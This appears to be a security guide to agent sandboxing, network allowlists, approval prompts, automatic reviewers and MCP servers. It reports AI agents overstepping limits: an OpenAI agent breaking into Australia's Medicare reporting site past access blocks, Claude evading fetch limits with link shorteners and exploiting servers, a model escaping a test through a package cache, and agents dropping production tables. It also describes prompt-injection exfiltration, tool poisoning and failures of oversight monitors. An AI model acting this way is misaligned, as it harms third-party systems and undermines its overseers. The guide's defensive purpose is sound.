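The setting in the middle row is easy to choose by mistake because the proxy is off by default. A user who turns on network access to install one package also gives every later command access to the whole internet. A list of permitted domains has no effect while the proxy that enforces it is off. Turning on the proxy but forgetting the list is harmless, because commands then can't reach any outside destination.

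Administrators can impose network rules through a separate requirements file. These rules start the filtering even without the user's proxy setting, but they don't turn on network access where the sandbox keeps it off. Full-access mode has no sandbox, so none of these limits apply.

Small differences in how a user writes a domain rule change what it covers:

| Rule | `example.com` | `api.example.com` | Other public sites |
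|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Yes | No | No |
| `*.example.com` | No | Yes | No |
| `**.example.com` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `*` | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a rule denies them |

A deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so an administrator can allow a company's subdomains and still block the one that accepts uploads. OpenAI advises treating a bare asterisk (*) as broad network access. Even a narrow wildcard covers subdomains that don't exist yet, and on services that give each customer a subdomain, it also covers other customers' pages.

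Codex handles addresses inside the user's network separately. Loopback addresses point to the same machine, where a developer may be running a database without a password. Private addresses point to other machines in the home or office. Link-local addresses point to devices on the same network segment and, on many rented cloud servers, to the service that issues credentials to programs. These systems often accept any request because outsiders can't normally reach them, but an agent's commands run inside the network.

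The proxy blocks all these addresses by default. A user who needs one local service can allow `localhost` or the service's exact numeric address. Wildcards do not count as exceptions, so allowing `*` opens the public internet but not the office network. The `allow_local_binding` setting opens local and private addresses in general. The proxy also blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on one machine, unless the user lists them. Some sockets control powerful programs, such as the one that manages containers, and OpenAI includes the word "dangerously" in the name of the setting that allows all sockets.

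### Where filtering by name falls short

Before connecting to a domain, a program looks up its numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), and the domain's owner controls that address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner supplies a public address when the filter checks the name, then changes it to the address of a machine on the private network before the program connects.

Codex looks up each hostname before allowing a connection. It blocks names whose lookup fails or times out, and names that resolve to non-public addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that reduces the risk of DNS rebinding, where a name resolves to a different address after the check, but doesn't remove it. To rule out rebinding, the software would have to connect only to the address it checked. OpenAI tells users who expect hostile DNS to also enforce egress limits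 at a lower layer, such as a firewall.

A firewall that filters by IP address can block legitimate services when their addresses change. OpenAI's example container for Codex includes an allowlist firewall, which the company describes as a starting point. Anyone relying on that firewall has to add protection against DNS rebinding and a way to refresh the addresses.

A DNS lookup can also leak data, because the request may reach a server run by the domain's owner. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers.

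Redirects cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortener gives a page a second address on the shortener's own domain. A filter that checks only the address the model supplied can miss the real destination, much as a check on a file's path can miss a symbolic link. The filter has to apply its rules again at each redirect.

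### Cached search and offline work

Many tasks need information from the web but don't require the shell to have network access. Codex has a separate setting for its search tool, which can be cached, live or disabled. Cached mode, the default, returns stored results from an index that OpenAI maintains, while live mode fetches current pages. Full access switches the default to live, so a user who chooses full access to solve a problem with folders also changes what the agent reads from the web.

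OpenAI uses the cache to reduce exposure to instructions planted in arbitrary live pages. Some risk remains because the index can also contain pages with planted instructions, and OpenAI says users should still treat the results as untrusted. Searching the stored index also sends nothing to the website, because the query goes to OpenAI. A live fetch is outbound traffic that gives the site the requested address, including anything written into it.

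Codex's cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages, applies the same idea to software packages. A setup phase with network access first installs the libraries the user has specified. The agent phase then runs offline unless the user enables internet access for that environment. Any secrets configured for the environment are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

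The order of the phases limits what a planted instruction can do. By default, an agent that reads a hostile comment in the project's code has neither the setup secrets nor a network connection for sending data out. Setup is less protected, because installing a package often runs its publisher's code, which in this phase has access to both the network and the secrets. The user therefore still needs to choose packages carefully and keep unnecessary secrets out of setup.

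A developer can approximate this arrangement on a laptop by installing the project's dependencies first and then starting Codex with the network off. However, the secrets stay on the laptop, where the agent can read them unless the developer blocks access.

### How OpenAI runs Codex on its own machines

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits Codex's outbound network access internally. Codex can contact expected destinations without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar domains, and can never contact certain other destinations. Administrators set this policy in a requirements file that employees cannot override.

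The sample file allows a Microsoft login address and all subdomains of openai.com. It denies pastebin.com, where anyone can post text for others to collect. It limits web search to cached results and restricts Codex to the read-only and workspace-write modes, which rules out full access. Codex logs each connection that the proxy allows or refuses. OpenAI's security staff use these logs to investigate alerts and to see where the rules block too much.

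NVIDIA recommends almost the same combination, in which the agent asks for approval by default and no user can approve a destination on a company-wide denylist. The denylist stops a tired employee from approving a destination that the company has already judged unsafe, but it would be weak alone because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. Whoever answers the request decides about destinations on neither list. At OpenAI that is often another agent, which can approve low-risk requests without interrupting the employee.

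The sample sets `allow_local_binding` to true, with a comment saying that this lets Codex interact with localhost. This line is worth checking before copying the sample. According to OpenAI's documentation, the setting gives wider access to local and private addresses, and a rule naming `localhost` would be enough for a single local target. OpenAI may want the wider access for its developers, but a company with unprotected internal services probably does not.

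### What an allowed domain permits

Putting a domain on an allowlist permits every use of that site, though the user usually has only one in mind, such as downloading a library. A code-hosting site that serves downloads also accepts uploads, comments and new projects, often from any account for which the caller has a key. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that does not decrypt it can identify which site a command contacts but not what the command does there.

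An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use Claude Cowork to steal a user's files through an allowed domain. Code in Cowork's virtual machine could contact only domains on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it. In the reported attack, a file in the folder that the user had shared with Claude contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

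Every component worked as specified. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, which limited the loss to the shared folder, and the proxy enforced its allowlist. But the design wrongly assumed that a trusted company's domain was a safe place to send data. Allowing the API also allowed uploads to anybody's Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now suggests treating it as a "capability grant", in which each entry gives the agent every function the domain offers.

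Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token, a temporary credential issued to that machine. The proxy rejects requests that use a key from a planted file. It also blocks the request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, because such a fetch would start outside the virtual machine and escape its network rules. Anthropic could not check the token on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer, and the information that identifies the session's token is available only inside the virtual machine.

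Few users can build this kind of check for each service they allow. A proxy has to decrypt traffic to read a token, which makes the proxy itself sensitive software. Anthropic found that the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed, while standard parts of its products, such as the virtual-machine software, worked as intended. For most people, a shorter allowlist is more practical. Before adding a domain, they can ask whether a stranger could receive data there. A site that only publishes documentation is much safer to allow than one where anyone can open an account and store files.

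The sample rule that allows every subdomain of openai.com is also broad by this test. OpenAI requires employees to log in to Codex through the company's own workspace. This controls which account Codex itself uses, but a command could carry a different account's key, and the Cowork report is a reason to check that case separately.

### When the instruction comes from the user

The agent in the Cowork case took its instructions from a file, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 they came from the user. An employee had pasted in a researcher's prompt that got the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The transfer succeeded in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, which the researcher wrote to succeed, so the result does not give a success rate for phishing in general. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

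Blocking either reads of the credentials file or connections to the outside address could have stopped the transfer. Once a user turns on Claude Code's shell sandbox, it denies network connections by default but lets commands read files outside the workspace.

The network limit also has to block the connection outright, because an employee who has just pasted the prompt believes the task is legitimate and may well approve the destination if asked. In this exercise, an allowlist of a few known services would probably have stopped the connection, because the address was unfamiliar. In the Cowork case, an allowlist was in force and did not help. A company that wants protection in both cases needs a narrow allowlist, some control over accounts at the listed services, and a block on reading the secrets.

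After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Damage to other people's systems

Limits on an agent's outbound network access are usually described as protecting the user's data. A series of disclosures in 2026 showed that they also protect people with no connection to the agent or its owner.

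Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent working inside OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the Australian government publishes figures about its public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had been asked only to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to the Medicare site. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

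OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to describe what the agent had reached. The site's server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface without requiring an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any access.

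The government gave a similar account, saying that the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He nevertheless called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, also reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

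The website should not have accepted such instructions from the public, and its owner has to fix that. But OpenAI had also given an agent with reduced safeguards a connection over which it could send live requests to government servers. Someone who deploys an agent controls its connection, but not the security of the websites it can reach.

The delay shows how hard it is to notice such damage from the agent's side. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. A user has a reason to look when an agent damages their files, but in this case the people with a reason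 to look did not know that an agent had visited.

On 26 September, ABC News reported that OpenAI's models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) described further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

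Anthropic's October report covers milder behaviour by Claude during evaluations and ordinary internal use. Besides the link-shortening cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

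Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the four intrusions during cybersecurity evaluations it had disclosed earlier. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders can't check it because the sites are unnamed. Anthropic still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

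Even Anthropic, which builds and studies AI models, did not have a complete list of which of its test runs could reach the internet. In July, it searched for intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a further set of runs that also turned out to be connected, and in August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion among them, dating from January. Smaller organisations would do better to confirm an agent's network access by trying it than by reading the settings.

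Both companies have since added controls that act during a run. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI's new monitoring should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for models that unexpectedly obtain internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of monitoring is a useful second layer, but removing a connection is safer than monitoring it, because an agent can send a request every few seconds during those 30 minutes and a classifier can miss things.

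### What restriction costs

When Anthropic added a shell sandbox to Claude Code that denies network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Most of what a coding agent does, such as editing files and running tests, needs no network connection.

Installing packages is the most common exception. With the network off, an agent that needs another library partway through a task has to stop or ask. In Codex's cloud version, the user can add the library to the setup phase and run it again, which takes time but keeps the agent offline. A local user can approve the one installation, or allow the domain of the package registry, the public site that distributes the libraries. Allowing the registry grants more than it appears to, because anyone may be able to publish there, and an agent that can install any package can be tricked into running a stranger's code.

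Larger organisations often put an internal cache between their machines and the public registry, and offer only approved packages. This is a good arrangement, but the cache becomes part of the boundary and needs the same care as the rest of it. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that, in a restricted test, an OpenAI model got out through an unknown flaw in such a cache and reached several outside services.

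Research is harder to restrict, because nobody can list in advance all the sites an agent will need for a good answer. If the agent asks for approval of every new domain, people stop reading the prompts. Allowing every domain gives it the freedom that OpenAI's agent had in June. An allowlist might not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because anyone listing sources for a study of Australian medical spending would have put the Medicare statistics site near the top.

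Cached search protects third parties better than an allowlist because the agent reads stored copies and sends the sites no requests. It would have kept the agent away from the Medicare server, but it might also have left the task unfinished. A reporting service generates many of its figures only on request, so an index of stored pages is unlikely to hold them all. Cached results can also be out of date, which matters for prices, news and recent software documentation.

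A reasonable compromise is to start research with cached search and no network access for the shell. If the agent reports that it needs a particular live source, a person can download the data into the workspace, or open that one site for a short session in which the agent has no private files. This adds a few minutes for someone comparing public statistics, but it would be unworkable for a company whose agents answer thousands of questions a day from live sources. Such a company has to accept open access and focus on keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and monitoring what the agent sends.

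## Deciding which actions need approval

A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent's conversation, such as an edited file, a sent email, a deleted database row or a purchase. Folder and network limits prevent some side effects, and an approval policy covers the rest.

Requiring approval lets the user stop an action, but it does not limit what the action can do once approved. If the agent holds an administrator's login and the user approves a database command, the command runs with all the administrator's privileges. The blast radius ends at the next authorization decision, so actions that need approval fall outside it only if the user considers each request. If the user approves everything, the radius includes those actions too.

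### Approval settings and sandbox modes

As of June 2026, Codex had three main approval settings. With `untrusted`, it runs only commands that it recognises as safe reads and asks before running any other command. With `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. With `never`, it does not ask at all. OpenAI lets users combine these settings with the sandbox modes:

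| Sandbox mode | Approval setting | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `on-request` | Reads files; asks before edits, commands or network use |
| Read-only | `never` | Reads files and can do nothing else |
| Workspace-write | `untrusted` | Edits files in the workspace; asks before running untrusted commands |
| Workspace-write | `on-request` | Edits files and runs commands in the workspace; asks before going outside it or using the network |
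| Workspace-write | `never` | Works inside the workspace and cannot ask to leave it |
| Full access | `never` | Runs everything, with no sandbox and no prompts |

The `never` setting has opposite effects in the read-only and full-access rows. In read-only mode, Codex cannot carry out an action that would have needed approval. This suits automated jobs, such as a nightly check of new code, where nobody is there to approve requests. With full access, the same action runs immediately under the user's account. The risk of running Codex "without approvals" therefore depends heavily on the sandbox mode.

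A granular setting shows the user some kinds of approval request and automatically rejects the others. A company can also write rules for particular commands. At OpenAI, Codex can, without asking, run commands outside the sandbox that list pull requests on GitHub and read logs from server clusters. Logs sometimes contain secrets, so the safety of such rules depends on what the developer's login can access.

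Approving one action can also approve later ones. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from a Codex session in which the user had asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a long shell script and included an option to allow the script's editing command without being asked again. Choosing that option would apparently have let Codex edit other files later without approval.

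Claude Code used to ask for approval before most edits and commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at that point, but Anthropic planned to change their default too.

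### Labels that a tool server writes about itself

A harness can judge many shell commands from their text, but the name of an MCP server's tool may reveal little about what the tool does. The protocol therefore lets servers attach annotations to their tools. Its official blog describes four annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server provides none, the protocol defaults to the riskiest value for all four.

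Codex always requires approval for a tool that its server labels destructive, even if the server also labels it read-only. This is a sensible way to resolve the contradiction, since a false "destructive" label only adds a click for the user. But it depends on the server applying that label. If the server instead falsely labels a destructive tool read-only, any harness that relies on the label can let a deletion run without a prompt.

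Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, harnesses must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A company can reasonably rely on annotations its own staff wrote for an internal server. Annotations from a stranger's server are at best information for the user. As of March 2026, though, most harnesses treated any installed server as trusted. The protocol advises developers to use annotations for convenience and to rely on network controls or sandboxes for safety guarantees.

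A model could classify the tools instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a Claude model use tools' descriptions to sort them by consequence, such as sending, spending or deleting. On a set of 120 tools that included many ambiguous ones, a rule forbidding one category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. The servers supplied the descriptions, and Yan did not test false descriptions, so the miss rate could be higher if a server supplied them.

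### How people answer prompts

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts in Anthropic's earlier data, and 97% by August 2026. Most of what a coding agent proposes is safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

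The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Even so, approval prompts are a weak control when people approve more than four in five obviously dangerous actions.

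Many users avoid some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. About half of the people who use its command-line version have written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow a whole scripting language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, typically because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

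Surveys suggest that people read some permission requests more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that if "every 10 seconds I have to click something", the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster.

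Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review may not catch the harm from such actions, because a deleted database or an exposed password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. The survey cannot explain why, but heavy users may encounter both more incidents and more approval prompts.

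Reviewers may also come to approve agents' code changes out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of such changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell.

### Prompts that describe consequences

People do better when a prompt clearly describes what will happen. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise 18 actions in a simulated day of errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison,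 but the plain descriptions and short session probably helped.

In another group, a model approved the routine actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable.

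An approval prompt that describes only the next action can hide the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the report contains.

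They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
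| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, because the adjusted reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. A person who can spend half a minute on each of five decisions a day can't do the same for two hundred.

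### Review by a second model

In Codex, a user can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which, unlike a person, does not get tired. The agent checks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy things. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and the policy denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review.

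Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different way to decide which actions need review. Reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and file changes outside the project. Its fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about those actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

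The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and text planted in a web page does not reach it directly. But its input sometimes doesn't show where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel.

Anthropic first tested auto mode on real actions by its staff's agents. Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, most of them presumably harmless, and caught about 83% of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean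 up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Later results favour automatic review over ordinary human review. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose auto mode for different work, so the mode may not explain the whole gap.

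In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a security company commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permissions bypassed, so auto mode accounts for little of their resistance. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol full access raised the attack success rate to 19.03%. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer.

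Anthropic sells auto mode and ran or paid for most of these tests, but it publishes the misses and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers who read every command closely could lose protection by switching to auto mode. Automatic review is an improvement for the much larger group who approve prompts without reading them or turn them off.

### Harmless commands and a missing gate

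*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for each command their AI agents ran because the prompts interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for production databases, which a company's live services use. While debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a table and everything in it, on production systems.

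The deletions did no harm because each developer had created the table as scratch space shortly before and meant to rebuild it. The company's review found that the commands were authorised and no production data was lost. But no control would have distinguished a scratch table from a table of customer records. The agents had the same access before and after the commands, and a different task could have led them to delete something else.

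Closing the two events as harmless would therefore have left the problem in place. Salomon and colleagues recommend keeping such a configuration on record until somebody fixes it or formally accepts the risk. To fix it, they propose giving agents read-only access to production by default, granting extra access temporarily when a task needs it, and requiring separate authorization before any command that changes the structure of a production database. That requirement would have stopped the agents only at commands that create, alter or delete production tables, whereas turning the old prompts back on would have interrupted routine work as well.

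The case is anonymous and the company's records are confidential, so outsiders can't verify it or tell how common such configurations are. Salomon and colleagues also work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. Still, the argument depends only on the combination of settings being possible, and a team can check its own settings and credentials for that combination.

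### Few gates or frequent review

The main reason to require few approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with each request, and finds that a guard can become less safe when it sends more actions to a person. This result comes from a calculation with an assumed rate of fatigue, not an experiment on people. Salomon and colleagues likewise warn that badly placed prompts become "click-through theater", and want controls placed where an agent's authority has serious consequences.

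A filesystem like YoloFS, which can undo an agent's changes, makes most prompts about files unnecessary. The user can then focus on actions that can't be reversed, such as sending data to a stranger, paying money or deleting something that has no backup.

There are also good reasons to review an agent's work frequently. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) observes that most agents work from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result. By then, an early misunderstanding may have spoiled hours of work. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm progress during the task. Frequent review can also improve security. In the invoice example, the user could have noticed the raw data entering the report several steps before the agent asked to send it. Irreversible actions are also hard to list in advance, because deleting a table can be trivial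 or disastrous depending on what is in it.

Users can review an agent's work frequently without approving every command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject plans as a matter of taste, so the figures do not measure safety, but they suggest that people engage more with decisions they can understand. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and also interrupt the agent more often.

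*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar move away from yes-or-no prompts. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add context before it runs. The paper also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

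For most users, the best arrangement is probably to review the plan at the start, check progress at a few points in a long task, and require approval for every irreversible effect outside the workspace. The agent can make ordinary edits and run tests without asking if the user can undo the edits. A company with thousands of unattended runs cannot review each plan, so it has to depend more on hard limits and automatic review.

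### Write controls at a tool gateway

A company can't easily rely on approval settings on each employee's computer, because they differ between products and users can often turn them off. A tool gateway puts the rules in one place. It is a service that every call from the agents to the company's tool servers passes through.

*WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, describes a system for rating the risk of AI agents' tools. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built it for its own staff and is now offering it to customers in a private beta. At first, Cloudflare's internal MCP servers could only read. When employees asked for tools that could also make changes, the company gave each tool one of four risk levels: read-only, minimal impact, contained write or critical. Cloudflare sets the level in its own configuration, so it does not depend on a server's description of itself.

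WriteGuard treats tools on the same server differently depending on their level. When an agent reads a proposed code change on GitLab, a code-hosting service, it gets the result as usual. If it posts a comment, WriteGuard adds a label saying that an agent wrote it and records the call. If it tries to merge the change into the main code, which at Cloudflare usually starts a deployment, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool runs, and a person has to do the merge. The agent can't ask for approval, so someone tired of approval prompts can't let the merge through out of habit.

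The labels instead distinguish an agent's changes from its user's. Cloudflare's agents act with their user's login, so the downstream service would otherwise record their changes as the user's own. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer whose agent closes thousands of bug tickets in an afternoon while the engineer also closes some by hand. Without labels, nobody could easily tell which tickets to reopen.

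Roe-Meschke and Johnson give no figures on how much harm WriteGuard has prevented or how often it blocks useful work. WriteGuard applies only to calls that go through the gateway, so if an agent's shell has a login for the same GitLab server, the company needs a matching limit on that login.

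## Adding Model Context Protocol servers

Cloudflare could set a risk level for every tool behind WriteGuard because it knew its own internal servers, but most people who add an MCP server get it from somebody else. Each server gives the agent another executor, with its own code, login and network route. It also gives outsiders another way to send text to the model.

### How a call reaches a server

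Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, uses a weather service as its example. The exchange has six steps:

1. The harness, which the specification calls the host, connects to the server. It starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and contacts a remote one over the web.
2. The harness asks which tools the server offers. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. Here the tool is `get_weather` and its input is a city name or zip code.
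3. The harness adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads, next to the user's request.
4. If the model needs the weather in New York, it writes a request that names the tool and the city. The harness applies its approval policy and sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs its own code, which may query a database or contact another company's service, and returns a result, usually as text.
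6. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model decides what to do next.

A server can also pause a call to request information from the user, such as a username. Until July 2026, the harness and server had to complete a handshake before any of this. Model Context Protocol (2026) then announced a revision that removed the handshake, so each request now carries the details the server needs. This makes large services easier to run, but it doesn't limit what a server's code can do.

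The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the harness show the user the inputs first so they can spot private data before it is sent. TechInformed reports that the specification acknowledges the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that gaps must be closed before anyone can use MCP confidently in security-critical settings. The agency's concerns include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logs.

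### What a new server adds

In Claude Code, a local MCP server runs outside the shell's sandbox, with the user's access to files and the network. A server for a note-taking app can also change the notes, using whatever login the user gave it.

The server also supplies the tool descriptions and results that the model reads. In an attack called tool poisoning, a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The model reads them as soon as the harness loads the tool list, even if it never calls that tool.

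Overt tool poisoning appears to be rare. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official public MCP registry in August 2026 and found no poisoned descriptions. However, the scan would have missed disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so for many servers it may have had no descriptions to check.

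Servers can interfere with each other too. If two of them offer a tool called `search`, the harness has to tell them apart, and the specification recommends adding a server label to each name. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes tests on unprotected systems in which a hostile server registered the name of a legitimate tool and received the calls meant for that tool.

### Local and remote servers

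Whether a server is local or remote determines what it can damage directly and whether the user can tell when it changes:

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Where its code runs | On the user's machine | On its operator's machine |
| What it can normally reach | Everything that the user's account can | The contents of each call, and whatever its login permits |
| Whether the user can inspect it | Yes, if the source code is available | No |
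| When it can change | When the user updates it, or at any start if the launch command fetches the latest version | At any time |
| What can contain it | A container or virtual machine around it | Limits on its login and on the tools the model may call |

A harness usually exchanges messages with a local server through a direct channel, but this channel doesn't restrict what the server can do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Therefore, if such a server harms the program that started it, the project doesn't count that as a flaw in the protocol's software. Anyone who wants to limit a local server's privileges has to do so separately.

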